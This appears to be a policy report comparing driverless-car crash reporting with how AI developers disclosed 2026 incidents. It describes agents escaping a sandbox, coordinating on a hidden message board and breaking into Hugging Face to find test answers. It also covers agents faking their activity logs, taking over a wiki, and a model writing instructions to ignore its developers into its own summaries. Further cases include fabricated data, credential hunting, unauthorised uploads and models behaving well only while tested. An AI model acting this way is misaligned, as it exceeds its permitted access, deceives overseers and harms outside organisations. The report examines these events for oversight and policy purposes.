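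Unlike an aircraft, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its tests. thezvi thinks it undermines them most in the case that matters, when the model is dangerous. The review by Mythos 5 also reported that Anthropic's system for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data, where models could learn what the tests look like.

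Anthropic's risk reporting can lag behind its new models. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the August report covered events only up to 15 July. Between its two reports, it introduced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Model 2. It promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, but it decides what counts as significant. For an internal model, it has 30 days to produce the analysis after deciding that the risks are significantly greater, and staff can be using the model throughout.

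OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the EU Model Report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that released a better model every few weeks could therefore skip this update every time. The new model would need its own report, but customers might keep using the old model, and people might have found new ways to misuse the old model.

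A developer that releases models this quickly could still write down, before testing begins, which results would delay a launch and who has the authority to delay it. If it published that dated document with the finished report, outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

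## How driverless-car companies reported crashes

Companies that build driverless cars have had to report crashes to the US government since 2021. They have the longest record of compulsory incident reporting among companies whose product is an AI system. Cruise lost its California permits after regulators found that it hadn't told them about the worst part of a crash, even though crashes on public streets are hard to hide.

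### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021), a legal blog. The order's crash-reporting rules cover fully automated cars, such as robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed while a human keeps watch. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

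NHTSA has since amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second and third relaxed the deadlines, and the third also narrowed which crashes companies must report.

| In force from | Serious crashes | Other crashes of automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Within one day | Monthly |
| May 2023 | One day for a death, hospital treatment or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist; five days if there was only an airbag deployment or a tow-away | Monthly |
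| June 2025 | Five days | Monthly, but minor damage counts only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The 2025 version also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a towed vehicle. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report confirming that they have nothing to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted the agency directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. These are sensible reasons, and the agency still expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

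In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to collect data on near misses and total mileage because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to require independent verification, which it thought would delay reports.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. The order defines a crash broadly and objectively to limit judgment calls, so a company has much less room to argue that an event doesn't qualify than a developer has under California's SB 53. The fines can also be much larger, at up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series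 of violations.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, with company names. Companies can ask the agency to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

### What Cruise told the authorities

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

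The next day Cruise met the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise intended to play the full video at every meeting, but connection problems sometimes interfered. Nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, because staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The blogger Luu wrote in notes on a law firm's later investigation that internet problems may have affected all but one of the meetings.

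The DMV maintained that it had seen only part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another agency. NHTSA and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, made similar complaints. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA under the general order. It gave journalists an incomplete video, and did not correct its press statement or release the rest of the video once it knew what had happened.

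The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The fines totalled about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of grounding the fleet. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing, among other reasons, the expense of expanding in a competitive market.

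### Why Cruise left out the dragging

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Cruise said the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators at the October briefings.

The lawyers mostly blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated procedures and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to brief regulators. Those colleagues discovered it while watching the video with the officials. Ziniti (2024), in *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident*, notes that 75 employees were in the company's online crisis channel, but none of them watched the full video for hours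 after it was available. Senior staff were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi, rather than the human driver, for the collision.

If the lawyers are right, the sociologists' account fits best. Cruise held the meetings and tried to show the evidence, but nobody made sure the regulators understood what had happened. The company treated making a video available as sufficient disclosure. A larger fine might not have helped much at the first meetings, when some of Cruise's representatives did not yet know about the dragging.

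The economic account explains the briefings less well. The woman was in hospital, the police were investigating and Cruise was trying to play the video to officials, so the truth was very likely to come out. A company that weighed the consequences calmly would have disclosed everything that morning. But employees may have thought mainly about the next day's headlines, and a company whose business depends on public trust had an obvious reason to keep attention on the other driver.

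Two facts weaken the law firm's explanation. Cruise was paying the firm, and the firm's finding about intent covered what staff said at the briefings, not the written report at issue in the criminal case. Cruise had known about the dragging for days when it updated that report, so leaving the dragging out looks more like an attempt to limit the company's exposure.

Fear of blame is the least convincing explanation. Employees who knew about the dragging failed to pass it on, but the published findings do not describe them as afraid of punishment. Giving individual engineers immunity would not have helped the briefing team decide what to say.

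### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into many Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others over time. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

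Repairing such a fault would likely produce a batch of old reports, and a company that wanted to hide the crashes had no reason to send them at all. But late reporting can still deprive investigators of evidence. Whether Tesla broke the rule may depend on what counts as receiving notice. The order's definition includes reports from the vehicle itself, so the reporting period could arguably begin when crash data reaches Tesla's computers, even if no employee has read it. SB 53 is similarly unclear about when an AI developer has discovered an incident.

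### What Tesla kept confidential

Tesla also withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes. For most of a year, it was the only operator of automated cars to redact every account completely, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It released all 17 in May 2026.

Most of the crashes were not the software's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of them. One operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. While the accounts were secret, outsiders could easily have blamed the software for both. The redactions hid facts that favoured Tesla's software as well as ones that embarrassed the company, which suggests a blanket policy more than a selective attempt to hide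 bad news.

Publication also lets outsiders check reports for mistakes. In a later batch, Electrek (2026) found one crash report in which the Tesla had stopped, according to the written account, but was backing up, according to a data field.

In a lawsuit over driver-assistance crash records, Tesla argued that they should stay confidential because competitors could use them to judge each version of its software, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The Washington Post, which sued NHTSA for the records, said the agency was withholding critical details about the crashes. In 2026 a federal judge mostly agreed with Tesla. The judge allowed the software versions and written accounts to stay confidential, but was not convinced that releasing data on the cars' operating conditions would do harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment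 Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

The commercial worry is therefore more than an excuse. But the other robotaxi operators face the same competition, and none of them redacted everything.

### Why Waymo publishes more than it must

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published crash data before the federal order existed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the collisions in 6.1 million miles of automated driving, including simulations of what would have happened if a human had not taken over. Waymo said it wanted to give the public relevant safety information. It now also publishes its mileage, which the order doesn't require.

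Waymo's crash figures are flattering, so publishing them is also good advertising. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of 7.1 million miles by Waymo's own researchers. The study found that, per mile, the company's driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers and 55% fewer crashes recorded by police.

Insurance claims are a better check, because the other people in a crash decide whether to claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it was not fully independent, but Waymo could not have produced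 these results by leaving crashes out of its federal reports.

Deaths are still too rare to compare in this way. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had about two deaths over Waymo's distance. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be due to chance.

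### Why counting crashes misleads

The number of crashes a company reports depends on three things:

reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company detects

NHTSA collects only the result. Suppose two invented companies have the following records.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 5 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |
| Crashes that happened | 100 | 20 |
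| Share detected | 100% | 50% |
| Crashes reported | 100 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 2 |

Company B's cars crash twice as often per mile as Company A's. But Company B misses half of its crashes and Company A misses none, so both report the same number of crashes per mile. Company A reports ten times as many crashes in total because its cars drive ten times as far.

Manufacturers vary widely in how well they can detect crashes involving their driver-assistance systems. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, but other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of just over 2,600 reported driver-assistance crashes, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. Tesla has the largest fleet of such cars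 in the United States and collects a lot of data from them, so its share is weak evidence that its system is more dangerous than its rivals'.

Accounting for mileage can considerably change how companies' crash records compare. California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage, and Chen and Shladover used those figures in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). In San Francisco, Waymo had about 14 crashes per million driverless miles. Cruise had about 59 in its pilot service and 64 after it got permission for full commercial service. Waymo drove about one million miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million, which implies roughly 14 and 45 crashes. Cruise therefore had about three times as many crashes as Waymo, but more than four times as many per mile.

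*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types because mileage data is lacking. If cars become much better at crossing intersections but improve less elsewhere, intersection crashes will make up a smaller share of the total. This method works for every company that files reports, but it cannot show which company is safer, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash doubled.

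NHTSA accepts these limits because it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies, and it can ask for a company's mileage once it starts an investigation. That is reasonable for the agency, but anyone choosing a robotaxi has to rely on companies that volunteer their mileage or on states that require it.

### What regulators did with the reports

The reports have had some practical effect. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA used them to encourage several voluntary recalls of automated driving equipment, and driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because their software let them hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved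 in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

These recalls are good evidence that the companies learned, because each ties a software change to a particular kind of failure. They are weaker evidence that the reporting rule prompted the learning, since Cruise's crash was already national news and Waymo has its own reasons to stop its cars from hitting gates.

NHTSA also learns of problems from sources other than crash reports. Weeks after Tesla launched its robotaxis, the agency contacted the company because people had filmed the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. In July 2026 it warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes. A patient can die if an ambulance is blocked,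 but the order does not require a report unless there is a collision.

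## What leading AI developers disclosed in 2026 and what outsiders found

Often only the developer can see what a model does during an internal test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. California's emergency office said that OpenAI's case, the first to become public, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law therefore left OpenAI to decide how much to reveal.

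OpenAI eventually revealed a lot about that case. But it said nothing about another case until outside researchers found it, and California alleges that the company has published only about a third of the incidents it admitted to state investigators.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, and switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board where they exchanged information, and that 700 joined the attack.

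News reports differ on when OpenAI found out. A Reuters story cited in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) said the company had not noticed for a week, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the first signs much earlier. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and a shorter account the company published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

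| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut it down |
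| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Both news reports were right, but they described different discoveries. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began. Some of its staff had known more than six weeks before the break-in that agents were communicating and going online without permission.

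The responders on 27 June had found the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not know about it. Cruise had a similar failure before its briefings to regulators, when knowledge did not reach the people who needed it.

The repairs in early July were also too narrow. Engineers closed the routes they knew the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were online again by the next day. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

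If a reporting law had covered these events, the deadline would have depended on which of these dates counted as discovery. If discovery was the alert on 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, during the intrusion. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began, when a regulator could still have asked why the test was running. If discovery was on 20 July, the deadlines would have been 4 August in California and 23 July in New York, too late to prevent anything at Hugging Face.

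### What OpenAI told the public

Hugging Face announced the attack within days of detecting it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but that the company did not know which model they used. The company had also told law enforcement.

OpenAI disclosed its role one day after making the connection. But it had little chance of keeping that role secret, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence. The economic account predicts disclosure when discovery is that likely. OpenAI's promptness is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a failure that only its own staff could see.

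Other AI executives soon demanded more detail, according to Fortune (2026), and on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Fortune also reported that Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack later that month, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August.

That report explains far more than the company statements that Richards and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database. For example, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task sometimes tried riskier and riskier methods instead of giving up. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in the test. Other developers can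 use these findings to check whether their own tests contain impossible tasks and whether their training rewards cheating.

The report is much less informative about OpenAI's managers. It records the advice on 27 June not to stop the test without explaining it, and says that OpenAI is separately reviewing its procedures for such incidents. The shorter account omits the 27 June alert from its timeline of 16 events. OpenAI did disclose the alert in the full report, which it published on the same day as the shorter account, but many readers will have seen only the shorter version.

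Outside investigators did not fill this gap. OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine how the models had behaved and publish their own report. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the first sightings in May and the discovery in July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew.

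The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped OpenAI check its findings, was working for OpenAI's lawyers, a common way to keep findings privileged. OpenAI published the technical findings anyway, so other developers could still learn about them. The unpublished material mostly concerns decisions by OpenAI's staff, which would especially interest anyone suing the company. This fits the view that fear of lawsuits shapes what companies disclose, though OpenAI may not have finished its internal review.

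### Why California did not require a report

California legislators held a hearing on the incidents on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI case had not met SB 53's threshold and that the companies' public disclosures were voluntary. When a legislator asked whether any reports had come in through the state's secure portal, Snow did not answer yes or no but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

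Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply. The fourth, deception of the developer, might have applied. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is similar to the earlier hypothetical in which a model lied about switching off its log.

Two conditions in the statute could still exclude the incident. One is that the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems too simple, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to find out whether models would falsify their logs or attack another company. KQED itself notes that nobody told the models to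 break into somebody else's servers.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which supports reporting it. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and they caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's view is therefore defensible, but another official could reasonably have reached the opposite one.

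The deception clause received little attention. The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and does not mention deception. If legislators' briefing omits the category, developers may also overlook it.

Even if SB 53 didn't apply, OpenAI may have had to report the event under the EU's Code of Practice, which it has signed. The Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. If the Code covered this event and OpenAI became aware of it on 20 July, the report was due on 25 July. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July would not have satisfied that duty. The company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities,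 but that does not establish whether the AI Office was among them.

### Anthropic checks its own logs

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs from its hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's cyber policy manager, Kyla Guru, told the California hearing that an outside company running the test had left internet access open by mistake, although Claude had been told it had none. The real organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test.

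Guru stressed that Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, had not broken out of a closed environment. The distinction is fair, but Claude had still entered the three organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic said it had halted its testing, told the organisations and asked an outside group to review the cases.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched logs it already had and published what it found within nine days. This is the clearest example from 2026 of one company's disclosure helping another to find a failure. The search was quick, so Anthropic had not found the failure earlier mainly because nobody had thought to look for it or considered it worth the effort.

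The search also had to be thorough. If each of the three cases appeared in only one log, a random check of 10,000 logs would have missed all three about 80% of the time.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its findings, because it did not have to and had a better chance than OpenAI of keeping them quiet. But going second was easier, because OpenAI had already drawn most of the attention and Anthropic could present its own cases as less serious. KQED pointed out in July that the other developers' silence did not mean they had no such incidents, and Meta later disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during testing.

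Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal website, that OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face was separate from other incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and the security company Irregular. Anyone counting incidents needs such clarifications, because several organisations may report the same event, or one report may cover several. Dubach notes that OpenAI revised its account as the investigation went on, and argues that corrections are harmless if the company dates them and explains what changed.

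### The wiki incident

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Somebody had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode.

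The agents had taken over the site in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks and had kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, whereas the wiki takeover had looked more like a research finding about model behaviour. It also said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. This explanation has some merit, because security teams have long-established procedures for telling a company that somebody has broken into its systems. But the wiki also belonged to somebody else, so by treating the takeover as research, OpenAI considered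 the incident mainly from its own point of view.

The Next Web argues that OpenAI's claim about standards needs qualifying because the company has signed the EU's Code. This is a good objection where serious breaches or serious harm are involved, but it is doubtful that posts on a wiki count as either. Even if they did, the Code requires a report to regulators, which would not have informed the public.

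If Reuters is right that OpenAI's leaders already knew about the wiki, slow log review does not explain why the company kept quiet about it. The leaders may have been overwhelmed by the larger incident or wanted to avoid a second bad story. OpenAI announced its plans for a reporting framework only after outsiders had exposed the case.

### OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework

OpenAI introduced the framework on 16 September. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) explain that any employee can flag suspected misaligned behaviour, and that safety and alignment teams then assign each case to one of three tracks.

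| Track | Time to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days reported |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating an incident, but legal, security and other obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues disagree. OpenAI also says it will lean towards publication when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

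This covers much more than SB 53 does, because it includes misbehaviour that hurt nobody. In that respect it resembles near-miss reporting in aviation, except that OpenAI decides what to publish and no neutral agency receives the original reports. The right of appeal might help an engineer whose manager wants to keep a case quiet, but the appeal goes to leaders of the same company.

The deadlines are weakest where outsiders have the most at stake. The attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of the wiki both involved third parties, so both would probably have gone onto the slowest track. Delay can be justified, for example to give the victim time to close a security hole before criminals hear about it. But the company could tell the victim at once and still set itself a deadline for telling the public.

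OpenAI published six incidents with the framework:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data.
- A model looked for other people's access credentials online, then fabricated earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
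- In October and January, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Models used an internal service to exchange answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate.
- Agents that had instructions to use only local files put a workbook on public hosting sites to share it.

A mandatory rule based on harm would miss events like these, and other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models. The earliest happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI's own deadlines did not exist then, so the delay did not break them. Because the first batch is a backlog, it does not show whether the company can meet those deadlines.

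Testing that would require OpenAI to publish both the date an employee flagged each case and the date it disclosed the case. If the six days start only when reviewers declare a case "ready for disclosure", the case could wait for months beforehand and still be disclosed on time.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are for the same kind of event, OpenAI had published at most 34% of the incidents it disclosed to investigators.

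If the complaint is accurate, anyone who relied on OpenAI's public reports would have greatly underestimated how often it lost control of its agents. However, the figures do not mean that the agents successfully attacked 80 organisations. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been minor or still under investigation, and the company may have combined several into one public report. The figures also do not establish that OpenAI broke its framework, which would depend on when staff flagged each case and which track they chose.

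The comparison also shows why public disclosure and reporting to authorities need separate measures. According to the state, OpenAI disclosed much more to investigators than to the public. But it gave them the larger number during an investigation that followed a major scandal, so this is poor evidence that companies report candidly to the state outside such investigations.

The complaint also describes an episode on 20 September, four days after OpenAI introduced the framework. During a training run, an agent allegedly escaped its closed environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is true, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such behaviour but still could not stop it quickly. In July, the alert that started its investigation came eight days after the break-in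 at Hugging Face.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's own report already establishes that agents attacked Hugging Face and that staff had seen earlier warning signs. Bonta also alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. To prove this, the state would need evidence about what managers knew and why they decided to continue, which OpenAI's report and the outside review mostly left out. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, so the public may learn more about those decisions from this case than from any voluntary report.

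OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had been open about its investigation and would keep cooperating with the attorney general. In the statement quoted by CBS News, OpenAI does not dispute the number of incidents. Anthropic and Meta also reported intrusions, which supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out but doesn't excuse a decision to continue a test after an alert.

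Bonta brought the case under public nuisance and unfair competition law. The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants orders requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

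### Why the companies disclosed when they did

The table compares who made each set of incidents public.

| Incident | Who made it public | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI |
| Claude's access to three organisations | Anthropic on 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Takeover of the German wiki | Outside researchers on 4 September | OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks |
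| Six incidents of misaligned behaviour | OpenAI on 16 September | The Hugging Face and wiki scandals, and several investigations |

OpenAI's disclosures fit the economic account fairly well. It disclosed incidents when exposure was likely but said nothing about a wiki that hardly anybody visited. By September, other incidents had also become more likely to be exposed. Bonta had announced an investigation, and according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, a group of Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve records of earlier intrusions, models using exposed credentials and any model leaving notes for future versions of itself. Two of the six incidents OpenAI published in September closely match items on that list.

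This overlap in timing and subject does not prove that legal pressure caused the disclosures. OpenAI may have found the same cases by searching its logs after July. It told legislators that its investigators had to review billions of agent actions, which makes some delay understandable. But slow log review cannot explain what happened on 27 June, when responders had already identified the activity and decided the test could continue.

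There is better evidence that OpenAI learned from the attack after it became public. It stopped training the main model involved on 25 July and restricted access to its weights. It also rebuilt parts of its testing environment and spent more on monitoring. These changes are the best sign of learning because they are dated, expensive and tied to the incident in OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could have published a shorter report and kept training if it were concerned only with its image.

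Concern for reputation can also help a company learn. A company that expects criticism after a public failure has more reason to repair its systems, and its safety staff can argue more strongly for extra resources. Worryingly, OpenAI made only small repairs while the problem was private. It kept the test running after the alert in June and resumed testing within two days of the outage in July. It made larger changes only after agents had attacked another company.

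### Proposals to widen the law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, but after the attack its leaders called for California to strengthen SB 53. They may have changed their minds about the risk. The company would also gain if its competitors had to publish or report similar failures, because a developer that discloses them voluntarily can currently look more dangerous than one that says nothing.

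Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. His claim is hard to test because the bill never took effect and companies might have disputed its wording too. Wiener also joined legislators from New York and Illinois, which have laws similar to SB 53, in calling on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

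On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked how California could require outside safety evaluators inside AI companies, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and a way to shut models down in an emergency. He also wanted proposals to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Assembly reviewed SB 53 at a hearing on 27 October. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts there.

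A wider reporting duty would help only if staff recognised the events it covered. At OpenAI, people noticed the warning signs but misjudged their importance. If the law required them to judge whether an event was serious, they could make the same mistake again. Legislators could instead follow the federal rule for driverless-car crashes, which defines a reportable event by simple facts. The law could, for example, require a developer to report whenever a model reached the internet after the developer had closed off access, or entered another organisation's system without permission. The first requirement would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in late May.

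Such a rule would also produce many reports about minor events, as the alleged total of more than 80 at OpenAI suggests. The state could accept brief notices for most of them and demand a full investigation only when a model affected an outsider or the same behaviour recurred after a fix. The rule should cover less powerful models too. One of the models in Anthropic's three cases was not a frontier model, and Guru suggested at the August hearing that legislators reconsider the law's computing-power threshold.

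California also began to regulate AI auditing in 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. As in Gujarat, much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

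Auditors would need more than financial independence from the company. METR and Redwood Research published findings on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI decided which 18 days they could examine and excluded its own response from their review. An audit law would need to let auditors choose the period, read staff messages about an alert, and ask who decided to let a test continue.
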